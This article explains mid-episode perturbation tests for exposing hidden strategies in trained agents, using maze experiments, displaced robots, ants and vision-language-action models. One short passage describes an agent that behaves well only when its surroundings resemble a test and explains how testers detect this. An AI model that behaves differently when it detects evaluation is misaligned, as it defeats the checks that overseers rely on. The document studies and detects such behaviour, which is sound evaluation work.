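# Mid-episode perturbation tests for hidden strategies in trained agents

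## What a mid-episode perturbation can show that watching cannot

In a mid-episode perturbation test, the tester lets a trained agent begin a task as usual, changes something partway through, and records what the agent does afterwards. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the perturbation is the tester's change, which may be to the agent's position, memory or observations. The agent may be a program that learned a task by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning), a robot arm, or a language model that works through a job by calling software tools.

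Perturbing an episode is worth the trouble because an agent can complete a task in a way its designers did not intend. This is a hidden strategy if nobody can tell it apart from the intended way by watching ordinary episodes. "Hidden" does not imply that the agent is concealing anything.

### The loop between agent and world

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, describe an agent and its environment with four quantities. At each time step t there is a world state w (everything true of the surroundings, including where the agent stands), an observation o (the part of the world that reaches the agent's sensors), a memory m and an action a. Four rules update them:

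- World: wₜ ~ P(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). The new world state depends on the old one and on the agent's last action.
- Observation: oₜ ~ P(oₜ | wₜ). What the agent receives depends on the world state.
- Memory: mₜ ~ P(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, oₜ). The agent combines its old memory with the new observation.
- Action: aₜ ~ P(aₜ | mₜ). The agent acts on what its memory now holds.

The sign ~ means "drawn from", so every rule leaves room for chance.

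The agent never has w itself, only o, which often leaves out something that matters. This is called partial observability. A card player, for example, has to remember which cards were discarded. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a robot that takes a block off one of two trays and, later in the task, has to put it back on that tray. By then both trays are empty and the camera image is the same whichever tray the block came from, so the robot needs information from earlier to choose the right one.

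A reactive policy, which chooses each action from the current observation alone, can fail at such a moment. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent trying to get from an office to a printer through places that look alike. If the agent has to treat those places as the same, any deterministic reactive policy needs an infinite number of steps on average.

### Four ways back to a hotel room

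A hotel guest who returns every evening to room 14, on a long corridor of similar doors, could find it in either of two ways. The guest could remember the number and read the door plates. This relies on internal state, which is information an agent carries inside itself from step to step. Or the guest could tie a scarf to the door handle in the morning and, in the evening, walk until the scarf comes into view. The scarf is external memory, which is information about the past that an agent stores in its surroundings, or in its own position, and reads back later.

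A third guest heads for the only door with a lamp above it. The guest did not put the lamp there, and no hotel rule ties it to the room, but the lamp has always marked the right door so far. An agent that works like this has an environment-cued policy, whose decision depends on a feature of the surroundings, intended or accidental. The fourth guest walks twenty-two paces from the lift, turns left and pushes the door open without looking at anything. This is an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions that the agent carries out regardless of what it observes.

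All four sleep in room 14 every night. Real agents can mix these strategies, and whether something is internal or external depends on what one counts as part of the agent. For a language-model agent, the transcript of its current session is internal state, and a notes file it saved to disk is external memory.

The printer agent fails because nothing in its environment records where it has been. If the environment did keep such a record, a reactive policy could behave as if it had memory. *Learning Policies with External Memory* treats this as a design option, in which the agent changes what it will later perceive so that a memoryless policy performs well.

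The most persuasive demonstration comes from the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell with no brain. It creeps toward food, leaves slime behind it and steers away from slime it meets. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) put food behind a U-shaped barrier, which traps anything that simply heads for the food. On clean agar, 96% of 24 slime moulds reached the food within 120 hours. On agar already coated in slime, where a mould's own trail no longer stood out, 33% did. To check whether the coating had dulled the moulds' sense of the food, the team compared the two surfaces without the barrier and found no evidence that it had.

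Software agents can learn to use their surroundings as memory without being told to. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were rewarded for reaching a goal in a grid and chose actions from the current observation only. An agent with 16 learnable weights per action collected more reward when the shortest path was visible on the floor than an agent with 64 weights and no path. The researchers had drawn that path, so the agent only had to read it. In a later experiment, each agent left its own fading trail. The saving in memory was statistically clear for agents with 256 weights but doubtful for those with 400, so the evidence that agents can both leave and read a trail is much weaker than the evidence that they can read one.

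### What a success rate leaves open

A tester who sees an agent succeed learns only that its strategy was adequate for the episodes it met. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) complain in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* that research on agent memory often overlooks this. An agent can appear to have long-term memory because the task permits a shortcut, or because the event it needs to remember is still within the window of recent steps it receives as input.

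Training can create a shortcut when the agent's own behaviour produces a correlation that the agent then uses. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In one of its toy tasks, the agent starts at the left end of a corridor, collects a nearby key and walks to a door at the far end. Its current observation does not show whether it holds the key, so at first it has to remember. Once it has settled on the shortest route, it always has the key by the third cell, so from that cell onward it can rely on its location instead of its memory.

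Suau and colleagues then started trained agents near the door, with no key. Agents trained with PPO, a method that learns only from runs of the current policy, improved on this changed task early in training, then got worse once they had settled on one route. Agents trained with DQN, which also replays older experience, did well in both versions. This difference was not visible in the ordinary corridor. The tests used tiny grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings, though they cite earlier reports of agents that relied on timers, their own posture or their previous actions.

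The gap also appears in much larger systems. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot arm's movements. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took models that succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and changed the scenes. Success rates fell, in some cases to zero. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, an arm told to fetch it still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

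Zhou and colleagues are too quick to attribute this to rote memorisation of action sequences and layouts, which would be close to open-loop play. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six such models, first by moving the requested object and then by leaving the scene alone and requesting a different object. In the second test, three models went to the location of the scene's original task, as if the instruction had not changed. The other three mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood during training, whereas a purely open-loop arm would not have responded to the new instruction. In the first test, one of the six models, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

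An agent may also use its memory badly. The policy that Zhang, Xiang and Chen examined on the block-and-trays task completed all 20 ordinary episodes. They then gave it pairs of different pasts that ended in an identical present. Its action differed within every pair, but it chose the right tray for both pasts on every repeat in only 20 of 64 pairs. This standard is strict, and the experiment does not estimate how often such moments occur in ordinary episodes. Still, a robot that starts toward the wrong tray can correct itself later, so completing the task is weak evidence that any single decision was right.

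### Observing a variable and setting it

Suppose the hotel now assigns the guest room 14 on half of 100 evenings and room 15 on the other half, and a porter always hangs the lamp over the assigned door. The open-loop guest is now wrong half the time, so varying the task can expose that strategy, unless the agent picks between two memorised sequences at the start. But the remembering guest and the lamp-following guest behave identically, so a tester can't tell them apart just by watching. The tester therefore tosses a coin each evening to decide which door gets the lamp, regardless of which room the desk assigned.

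| Evenings with the lamp over 14 | Remembering guest enters 14 | Lamp-following guest enters 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The porter hung it there | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| The coin toss put it there | about 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The first row shows conditioning. The tester selects the evenings on which the lamp happened to be over 14, and P(enters 14 | lamp over 14) is 1 for both guests. The second row shows setting, written P(enters 14 | do(lamp over 14)), which is 0.5 for one guest and 1 for the other. The do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, fixes a variable's value in place of the rule that normally determines it and leaves the other rules alone. The lamp's position then no longer depends on the desk's assignment. Five evenings on which a careless porter put the lamp over the wrong door would also be enough to tell these two guests apart. Perturbation supplies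 such evenings when ordinary running offers few or none.

Déletang and colleagues measured this pattern in two trained agents. A reward lay at the left or right end of a maze, and the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the reward's side. Both agents went to the reward about 99% of the time. When the experimenters set the reward's side independently of the floor, one agent still found it with probability 0.996. The other had been using the floor to choose a side, and its probability fell to about chance, 0.536 when the reward was on the left and 0.473 when it was on the right.

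In that experiment, the reward was moved before the agent took its first step, which is early enough when the suspected cue is present from the start. Testing memory requires a later intervention, because the agent has nothing to remember until it has observed something, and no external record to consult until it has made one. The tester therefore waits until the agent has observed or recorded the information, then intervenes before the agent acts on it. The tester can set any of the four quantities in the loop: moving the agent sets part of w, resetting its memory sets m, forging a tool result sets o, and forcing a move sets a.

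Déletang and colleagues claim that only an intervention can distinguish internal memory from memory off-loaded onto the environment. In their test, a network with no memory cells passed a memory task by keeping close to one wall. Inspecting the architecture would have been enough to show that this network had no internal memory, but it would not show whether a network that has memory cells uses them.

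### What the tester needs

Most of these tests treat the agent as a black box. The tester needs control of the environment or the agent's actions to move an object, edit a file or force an action. Resetting or swapping a memory requires write access to that memory, whether it is a vector of numbers or a transcript, but doesn't require changing the network's weights.

Some questions require access to the model's internals. Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked particular connections inside π0.5 while it reached for moved objects. By a stricter count than before, the intact model reached them in 29 of 200 episodes. When they blocked the route from instruction to action that passes through the image, it reached none. When they blocked the direct route instead, it reached 64. The model was therefore locating the object and using that information, but a competing shortcut often overrode it. Showing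 this required both moving the objects and blocking connections. In the familiar scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with its direct route blocked, so blocking connections alone would not have been enough.

Most perturbations take little compute if the simulator can save and restore states. Déletang and colleagues fix the random seed so that a run repeats exactly, and can then rewind to any step, change one thing and run a new branch from there. Both branches share the same history and seed, so any later difference comes from the change, and only the remaining steps need extra compute. For a language-model agent, the equivalent is a copy of the transcript and a snapshot of the computer it works on. A physical robot and its surroundings can't be copied exactly, but roboticists have long studied the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which someone moves a robot to a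 new place without giving it any information about the move.

### Why it matters before conditions change

A hidden strategy does no harm while conditions hold. Suau and colleagues note that habits save memory and computing power, and some external memory is welcome, such as the notes a coding agent keeps for itself. The four guests behave alike until a cleaner takes the scarf or an electrician moves the lamp, and the manager learns who was relying on which cue only when a guest walks into room 15 by mistake. With an agent that drives machinery or holds passwords, finding out this way could cause serious harm. A perturbation test reveals the strategy while the tester can still retrain the agent, restrict it or keep the cue in place.

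Running more ordinary tests is a poor substitute for perturbation, especially when the agent responds to signs that it is being tested. An agent that behaves well only when its surroundings resemble a test has an environment-cued policy, and it will pass every test that contains the cue. To find this dependence, the tester has to add or remove the cue while keeping the rest of the task fixed, and compare the agent's behavior.

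## Writing down the rival strategies and what each predicts

A perturbation separates two strategies only if they lead to different behaviour after it. In the hotel, moving the lamp separates the remembering guest from the lamp-following guest, but not from the guest who ties a scarf to the handle, who also ignores the lamp. Before running a test, the tester therefore writes down the strategies that would produce the observed success, works out what each would do after each available perturbation, and picks a perturbation for which the predicted behaviours differ.

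### Choosing a perturbation on which the rivals disagree

Déletang and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with two rival hypotheses about which of two agents leads. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. The leader chooses its direction at random. The other agent copies the leader within the same step, except that 10% of the time it acts at random. A tester can't identify the leader by watching, because the two agents mostly move together whichever one leads. The probability that blue leads therefore stays at 0.5 whatever the tester sees.

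The tester then forces red to step left. If blue leads, it ignores red and goes left half the time. If red leads, blue copies it and goes left about 90% of the time. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

- Blue goes left: P(blue leads) ≈ 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36
- Blue goes right: P(blue leads) ≈ 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83

The team's simulated runs gave 0.361 and 0.823. The ratio between the two predictions determines how far the tester's belief moves. A ratio of 0.5 to 0.9 is weak evidence, and 0.5 to 0.1 is stronger. A good perturbation makes the ratio extreme, so a few runs are enough.

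This calculation compares only the strategies on the list. Déletang and colleagues call finding the right hypotheses the main challenge of their method. They concede that the floor in their grass-and-sand maze was easy to spot by eye, which will not be true in general.

Strategies that demand little of the agent are especially easy to leave off the list. *Sooner than Expected* (2016) discusses a task meant to require one bit of memory. A robot has to turn round when its sensor reaches an extreme value, and in between it has to remember which way it is heading. But the environment never changed size, so a controller could read its sensors once, at the first step, work out which of two environments it was in, and play one of two pre-programmed trajectories to the end. The suggested check is to change the size of the environment or the steepness of the gradient that the robot senses. This kind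 of strategy, which is open-loop after the first step, belongs on the list for any task with a cue at the start and a fixed layout afterwards.

### A push in a T-maze

The T-maze that Déletang and colleagues used to test memory is such a task. The agent starts at the foot of a corridor, where a floor tile is either grass or sand. Grass means the reward is at the left end of the crossbar, sand means the right end, and the two occur equally often. The agent sees only one tile around its body, so it soon loses sight of the cue.

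Because the corridor is wide, the agent can use its position to store the cue instead of remembering it. It can keep to the left after grass and to the right after sand, then turn toward the nearer wall at the top.

The team tested two agents. Agent a has a layer of LSTM cells, recurrent units that carry information from one step to the next. Agent b is a convolutional network with no such layer. Both nearly always reach the reward.

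Three variables describe a run. F is the floor cue, P is the side of the corridor on which the agent stands partway through, and T is the side on which it finishes. In the team's causal graph, an arrow means that one variable directly influences another:

- F → P: the cue affects which side of the corridor the agent takes.
- P → T: that side affects where the agent finishes.
- F → T: the cue affects where the agent finishes by some route other than position. With the cue out of sight, that route is internal memory.

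If the agent stores the cue F only in its position P, the arrow F → T is missing. In ordinary runs P almost always agrees with F, so those runs can't show whether F → T exists. The team therefore made P and F disagree by pushing the agent to the opposite wall after three steps, when it was near the end of the corridor, and then letting it continue. An agent that stores the cue only in its position should then finish on the wrong side nearly every time, while an agent that remembers the cue should cross back. The team chose at random which runs included a push and estimated the probabilities from 1000 runs for each case.

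| Probability of finishing on the correct side | Agent a (LSTM) | Agent b (no memory layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The repeated 0.996 probably means that every run succeeded. The team used a flat prior, which estimates the success rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k successes in n runs. If 1000 runs were split evenly between the two cues, and between push and no push, each figure is based on about 250 runs. The estimate is then 0.996 if all 250 succeed, 0.107 if 26 succeed, and 0.004 if none do.

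Agent b's scores after the push are informative because they are far below one half. If the push had only confused the agent and it then guessed, it would still have finished on the correct side about half the time. Agent b finished on the side the team had pushed it to. The scoring is still ambiguous, because T records only the side on which the agent stands when the episode ends. An agent that froze against the wall after the push would get the same score as one that walked to the wrong end. Recording "neither end" as a third outcome would separate the two cases. Sham perturbations, which interrupt a run but leave the tested information intact, are the general way to resolve this kind of ambiguity.

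### Rejecting one strategy without identifying another

The grass-and-sand maze from the same report needed two manipulations to reach a comparable conclusion. One agent had trained only on mazes in which the floor type matched the reward's side, and the other had trained on all four combinations. Setting the reward's place independently of the floor cut the first agent's success with a reward on the left to 0.536, a figure that the team computed by averaging over floors:

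P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f)

Here R is the reward's location, T is the end the agent chooses, and the sum runs over the two floor types f. An agent that chooses based only on the floor type goes left almost always on one type and almost never on the other. Each type has probability one half, so the average is about 0.5. But an agent that chose an end at random would also score 0.5. The drop therefore rules out the intended strategy of heading for the reward, but it doesn't identify the strategy the agent uses.

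Setting the floor instead of the reward distinguishes guessing from following the floor. An agent that guesses should still split evenly, while one that follows the floor should go where the floor indicates. The first agent went where the floor indicated with probability 0.996 on one floor and 0.987 on the other. The second agent did so with probability 0.515 and 0.497, so the floor made no difference to its choices.

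The tester can run that second manipulation only if they have thought of the floor. The push in the T-maze serves both purposes at once because it puts the suspected variable, position, in conflict with the cue. A tester who already has a specific shortcut in mind can test for it more efficiently by manipulating the shortcut than by manipulating the intended target and seeing whether performance falls.

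### An agent that has memory but stores the cue elsewhere

Agent b's architecture ruled out internal memory, so it serves as a check on the push test, which correctly indicated that agent b had none. Agent b also helps to interpret agent a. A mark near the junction that happened to match the reward's side could have guided agent a back after the push without any memory. Training would have strongly favored using such a mark in a network without memory, but agent b evidently did not learn to use one.

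A tester should worry instead about a network that has memory cells and passes the task but still stores the cue in its position. Neither of the two T-maze agents does this.

In *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2016) evolved neural controllers for simulated wheeled robots by repeatedly mutating the controllers and keeping the better ones. The robots drove through a double T-maze with two junctions in a row and four possible destinations. Two green markers in the first corridor, each on the left or the right, indicated which turns to take. One controller design connected sensors directly to motors and had no memory. A second added six internal neurons whose activity depended partly on their own previous activity. A third also connected those neurons to one another.

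The best robot of each design reached the right destination in 71.7%, 92.8% and 96.3% of ordinary trials respectively. The difference between the two designs with memory was not statistically significant. All three robots used their position. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* (Pezzulo and Nolfi, 2019) describes the memoryless strategy as moving toward one side of the corridor in response to the markers, keeping that relative position, and later turning according to it.

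Carvalho and Nolfi then moved the robots, partway through a trial, to positions and headings that normally led to a different destination. In 98% of cases, the memoryless robot and the robot with six unconnected memory neurons went to the destination that matched their new position. The displacement revealed that the second robot lost track of its destination when moved, even though it had memory and succeeded in more than nine trials out of ten.

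That robot did use its memory to approach the markers along a steadier path than the memoryless robot, which made its first response to them more reliable. A push therefore tests whether one particular piece of information is in memory, and an agent that fails may still be using its memory for other purposes. Carvalho and Nolfi displaced only the best robot from ten evolutionary runs of each design, so their result shows that this can happen, but not how often.

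Where an agent stores a cue can also depend on what it can do while the cue is present. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) describes an experiment by Beer and Williams (2015) in which a robot had to compare an object with a cue it had met earlier. The robot stored the cue in its relation to its surroundings. Information about the cue stayed in its neural activity only when the experimenters prevented it from moving during the cue. A tester who knows the architecture and the task may therefore still be wrong about where the agent stores the cue.

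### Mixed strategies

The robot with interconnected memory neurons behaved differently from the other two. When it could move immediately after being displaced, it still reached the original destination in 60% of cases. That fell to 20% when the experimenters held it in the new position for one second, and to zero when they held it for three seconds.

This robot was using both its position and an internal record. A recovery rate of 60% alone does not show how the two combined. The robot might have relied on memory in some trials and on position in others, or it might have used both every time and followed the stronger signal. The holding times show that the internal record did not last on its own. Plausibly, the robot's position normally refreshed the record, and a few seconds in the wrong position overwrote it.

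Carvalho and Nolfi evolved another robot of the same design while randomly disturbing its position in half of the trials. It recovered from most displacements, even after being held for three seconds, a delay that erased the earlier robot's memory. The two robots' success rates in ordinary trials did not differ significantly.

Agent a in the T-maze may also have had a mixed strategy. Its score of 0.996 after the push means that it followed its memory rather than its position when the two conflicted. But in runs without a push, it kept to the side that the cue indicated, with probability 0.984 after grass and 0.996 after sand. Its position therefore also indicated the cue, so it might have been able to rely on the nearest wall if its memory had failed. A push cannot reveal this fallback because it leaves the memory intact.

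To test whether an agent can succeed without its memory, the tester wipes the memory and leaves the agent where it stands. If it still succeeds, it is getting the answer from its surroundings. Wiping its memory and pushing it in the same run should then send it to the wrong end. Déletang and colleagues did not run this test because they manipulated only the environment and the agent's behaviour.

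### Reactive controllers whose behaviour depends on the past

Agent b is reactive, yet the end it chose depended on a tile it could no longer see. Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005), in *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, examined this apparent contradiction by giving a simple simulated agent a reactive controller and two tasks that seem, to an outside observer, to require internal state: visually guided orientation with inverted sensory input, and object discrimination. They attributed the agent's performance to its recent history of interaction with its environment, and concluded that one cannot deduce the properties of behaviour from the controller alone.

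"The agent has memory" and "the agent has no memory" are poor entries for the tester's list, because a reactive controller with no internal memory can still act on past information held in its surroundings. A better entry specifies where the information is after the cue disappears and before the agent decides.

Martin and colleagues, whose grid agents needed fewer weights when a path was visible on the floor, tried to quantify what the surroundings contribute. They define an artifact as an observation o that an agent can make only if it made a different observation o′ at some earlier step. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page before closing the book. Finding the folded page guarantees that the reader has already seen it unfolded.

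Their theorem is that a history containing an artifact can lose one observation without losing any information about what comes next. The proof uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let H be the history up to time t, ending in the artifact o, and let H′ be the same history with the earlier observation o′ deleted from step t − k. The chain rule for mutual information gives:

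I(oₜ₊₁; H) = I(oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(oₜ₊₁; oₜ₋ₖ | H′)

The last term is the extra information in the deleted observation once H′ is known. H′ still contains o, which determines the deleted observation, so the term is zero and H′ is as informative as H.

The proof requires complete certainty that o′ occurred and at which step. Agent b's wall doesn't quite provide this. Its position figures from unpushed runs imply that when the agent is on the left, the cue was grass with a probability of about 0.985. Martin and colleagues leave the case of partially informative artifacts to future work. The push completely breaks the link between the cue and the wall, because it puts the agent beside the right-hand wall after it has seen grass.

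Martin and colleagues quantify externalized memory by comparing an environment that contains the artifact with one that doesn't. If an agent with capacity C does at least as well with the artifact as a larger agent of the same design, with capacity C′, does without it, then C′ − C is an upper bound on the memory that the environment supplied. Over 30 runs, the average total reward was 6,467 for an agent with 16 weights and the shortest path visible, and 1,921 for an agent with 64 weights and no visible path, so the bound is 48 weights per action.

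The paper's formal definition is flawed because it considers only agents without the artifact whose capacity C′ is at most C, so C′ − C can never be positive. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Martin and colleagues correct this by requiring that, without the artifact, some larger agent does no better and every agent of the same size or smaller does worse.

These agents never earned a reward for following or leaving a path, yet even randomly drawn paths helped them. Agents with 256 weights and a random path collected 8,292 on average, while agents with 400 weights and no path collected 6,434. Geometric landmarks also helped. This is good evidence that agents use visible structure without being told to.

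It is weaker evidence about memory. A landmark makes places easier to tell apart but doesn't record what the agent did, so an agent that uses it has an environment-cued policy. Martin and colleagues use "memory" to mean the number of weights an agent can learn, not a cue it holds during an episode. For the agents in these comparisons, the number of weights also determined the size of the image they saw (4 × 4 pixels for 16 weights and 8 × 8 for 64), so the 48-weight difference reflects image size as well as storage. The neural-network agents all received the same image, and some sizes of network also showed the effect.

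The method also compares agents that were trained separately, with and without the artifact, so it doesn't show whether a particular trained agent is relying on the path in a given run. To test that, the tester would have to erase the path partway through the run.

### Predictions for the floor-memory T-maze

Suppose the agent has seen the grass cue, the reward is on the left, and the agent is partway along the corridor. Five strategies would explain its success in normal episodes. It may store the cue in its internal state, in its position near the left wall, or in its internal state with its position as a fallback. It may follow an accidental mark at the junction that always appears on the reward's side. Or it may have read the cue at the first step and be carrying out a fixed sequence of moves.

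The tester can choose from four perturbations. The push moves the agent to the right-hand wall near the end of the corridor. The memory reset returns the agent's internal state to its starting value without moving the agent. The cue change puts a sand tile in the agent's path halfway along the corridor. The overridden action replaces one forward step with a step to the right.

None of the four perturbations separates all five strategies. The push identifies the agent that uses its position, and overriding one step identifies the agent that follows a fixed sequence. An agent with a fallback and an agent that follows the mark both go left after a push or a reset alone. After both in one run, the agent with the fallback should go right and the mark-follower should still go left. The mark-follower goes left in every column, as a perfectly reliable agent would, so the direct test is to move the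 mark. The cue change is the hardest to interpret, because an agent that never saw two cues in one training episode may do something that none of the strategies predicts.

| Strategy | Push to the right wall | Memory reset | Cue change to sand | One overridden action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state only | Crosses back, goes left | Correct about half the time, averaged over both cues | Right if the new cue replaces the old one, otherwise left | Left |
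| Position only | Right | Left | Right, if it has room to cross the corridor | Left, because one step does not bring it nearer the other wall |
| Internal state, with position as fallback | Crosses back, goes left | Left | Right if the new cue replaces the old one, otherwise left | Left |
| Accidental mark at the junction | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Fixed sequence chosen at the first step | Plays its remaining moves and stops short of the left end | Loses its place in the sequence | Left | Turns one row too early and runs into the corridor wall |

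## Moving the agent or overriding its actions

The push in the T-maze was a displacement, in which the tester pauses an episode, moves the agent and lets it continue with its internal state unchanged. Roboticists call this kidnapping if the agent isn't told about the move. Overriding an action is a one-step displacement, because the agent continues from a place it would not have reached by its own choice. In both cases the tester should record the agent's later path as well as whether it succeeds, because different strategies can lead to the same outcome.

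### Where to put the agent and how far away

The tester should move the agent to a place from which the rival strategies would send it in visibly different directions. In *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing*, experimenters caught ants at a feeder 125 cm from their nest and released them 50 cm to the left or right of it. An ant that kept to its usual homeward direction would end up 50 cm to the side of the nest, while one that steered by its surroundings would have to turn about 22° toward the nest (the angle whose tangent is 50/125). Ten centimetres after release, the ants' average heading was within about 7° of the usual direction, so they were not yet steering by their surroundings. Moving them only 5 cm would have separated the two predictions by about 2°, too little to see.

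Moving an agent a long way may make it fail for reasons unrelated to its strategy. In *A Biologically Inspired Global Localization System for Mobile Robots Using LiDAR Sensor* (2021), a standard program for estimating a robot's position took 60 seconds to recover from a short displacement and never recovered from a long one. The test included only one displacement of each kind, but the result is a reason to try several distances.

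The tester also has to know whether the agent's sensors reveal the move. Agarwal, Tamjidi and Chakravorty (2015), in *Motion Planning in Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces (M3P)*, consider a robot with a laser scanner in a building with four identical rooms. If someone carries it from one room to another, its scan doesn't change. An agent that remembers its room and an agent that reacts only to the scan would both carry on as before, so the tester can't tell them apart until the robot goes through a door and detects something distinctive. Many simulated agents, by contrast, receive their own coordinates as an input, and these reveal the move at the next step unless the tester falsifies them.

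### Desert ants and the stored way home

The clearest displacement results come from the desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis*, which forages on North African salt pans with almost no landmarks. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the ant takes its direction from the sky and its distance partly from counting its steps. Through a process called path integration, the ant combines these into a continuously updated record of the nest's distance and direction, known as the home vector.

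Markus Knaden and Rüdiger Wehner carried ants from a feeding site straight to the nest entrance. Despite the nest's smell, the small landmarks around it and other ants running in and out, the ants hurried away in the direction that would have led home from the feeding site. The home vector returns to zero only when an ant is inside the nest, whether it walks in or the experimenter forces it in.

Moving the agent to the goal is a useful test because nearly every strategy that relies on the surroundings would make it stop there. If the agent leaves, it is acting on something it carried over from before the move.

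These ants continued on their old course because they had stored a direction and a distance from their own position, and the experimenter made both wrong by carrying them. The T-maze agent only had to remember "left", which still applied after the push, so its memory made it cross back to the correct side. Because memory can produce either response, the tester has to specify whether the agent is supposed to have remembered something, and what, before interpreting a displacement.

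An open-loop policy would also have carried the ants away from the nest, but Voegeli and colleagues found evidence against that explanation. They trained ants to visit two feeders along separate channels, then removed the first feeder and opened a new channel that led from its location toward the second. The channel walls hid all landmarks. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn back on the second feeder's side, although they had never walked that route. Ants that knew only one feeder split 8 to 9 between the two sides. The new route is consistent with stored vectors but not with a fixed sequence of actions.

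An ant that has run the full length of its stored vector without finding the nest starts to search. *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* describes loops of increasing size that keep returning to the place where the vector indicated the nest, with wider loops after longer trips. The centre of the search can show how much an animal relies on its vector. In *A dung beetle that path integrates without the use of landmarks*, experimenters moved 27 beetles by 50 cm together with their feeder. The centre of the search shifted by 94% of the displacement sideways and 87% lengthwise. The shift would be 100% for a beetle that relied entirely on its vector and zero for one that fully corrected for the move.

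The balbyter ants used both sources in turn. They ran toward the nest's expected place for an average of 48 cm after a move to the left and 65 cm after a move to the right, then curved toward the real nest. A tester who recorded only whether they reached the nest would not have detected the stored vector.

| Behaviour after the move | Strategies that would produce it |
|---|---|
| Continues on the old course | A stored direction and distance; a fixed sequence of moves; almost any strategy if the new place looks like the old one |
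| Heads for the original goal | A remembered goal combined with a current sense of place; a cue visible from the new place |
| Heads for the goal that matches the new place | The agent's position serving as its external memory |
| Searches | A stored course that has run out; a detected mismatch; a habit of exploring when no familiar cue is in view |
| Freezes, hits obstacles or makes illegal moves | Any strategy, in a state unlike those met in training |

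A second manipulation can separate strategies that respond the same way to the first. For example, carrying the agent to a new position doesn't distinguish a stored home vector from a fixed action sequence, but forcing the agent to walk a detour can. An agent with a home vector updates it during the detour and adjusts its course, while an agent playing a fixed sequence misses the goal by the distance the detour moved it.

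### Robots with a wrong belief about their position

Roboticists developed the same manipulation to test recovery, and call it the kidnapped-robot problem. They usually trace it to *Error correction in mobile robot map learning* (Engelson and McDermott, 1992), which argued that robots that learn maps need ways to detect and correct errors, since efforts to prevent errors will reach diminishing returns. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the problem as one where the robot was tracking its position successfully before it was moved, so it has to recover from a badly wrong belief about where it is.

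Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011), in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, distinguish this from the wake-up problem, in which the robot knows that someone has moved it. Their robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for every place it might be. When a sensor reading s arrives, it updates the probability of each place l:

Bel(l) ← α × P(s | l) × Bel(l)

P(s | l) is the probability of that reading at place l, and α rescales the results so that they sum to one. Because the rule multiplies by the old belief, a confident belief in the wrong place is harder to correct than a belief spread evenly over all places.

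Suppose a building has ten rooms, and each reading is nine times as likely in the robot's true room as in any other. A robot that has just started up assigns every room a probability of 0.1, so one reading puts the true room ahead of any other by 9 to 1. A kidnapped robot that assigns 99% probability to its old room gives the true room about 0.0011. After three readings the old room is still slightly ahead, and the fourth puts the true room ahead by about 7 to 1. If the robot assigns the true room a probability of exactly zero, no number of readings can raise it.

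A high recovery rate therefore doesn't show that a robot relies on memory, and may show the opposite. *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (2026) tested a method that works out the robot's position from scratch at every step. The team picked up the robot and put it down at ten places in a laboratory, and the method found the robot's position in under a second every time. In an apartment it also succeeded in all ten cases, taking 12.3 seconds on average. A standard program, nav2-amcl, succeeded in seven cases in the laboratory and two in the apartment, even though the team told it to start a global search each time, which left it only the easier wake-up problem.

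Carrying a position estimate forward can delay a robot's recovery after it is moved. *Hybrid Neural Network-Based Indoor Localisation System for Mobile Robots Using CSI Data* (2025) compared position estimates with and without a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from the previous estimate. After a kidnapping, the filtered estimates took longer to converge on the robot's true position than the unfiltered ones.

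*SLAP* (Agha-mohammadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) separates recovery into detecting the kidnapping, finding the new position and still reaching the goal. Much current work concentrates on finding the position. *Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for a stationary robot in a known map, using one laser scan and no earlier estimate. Its average success rate was about 27 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing method. But the robot in this version of the problem has no wrong belief about its position, and a tester needs one to look for reliance on memory.

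### Kidnapping agents that follow written directions

In *StratXplore*, Gopinathan, Abu-Khalaf and colleagues (2024) tested simulated agents that follow instructions such as "walk out of the kitchen past the dining table". An agent succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. The researchers moved agents mid-episode to four kinds of places: one the agent had already visited, one on the correct route, one within three steps of its current path, and a random one close to its trajectory.

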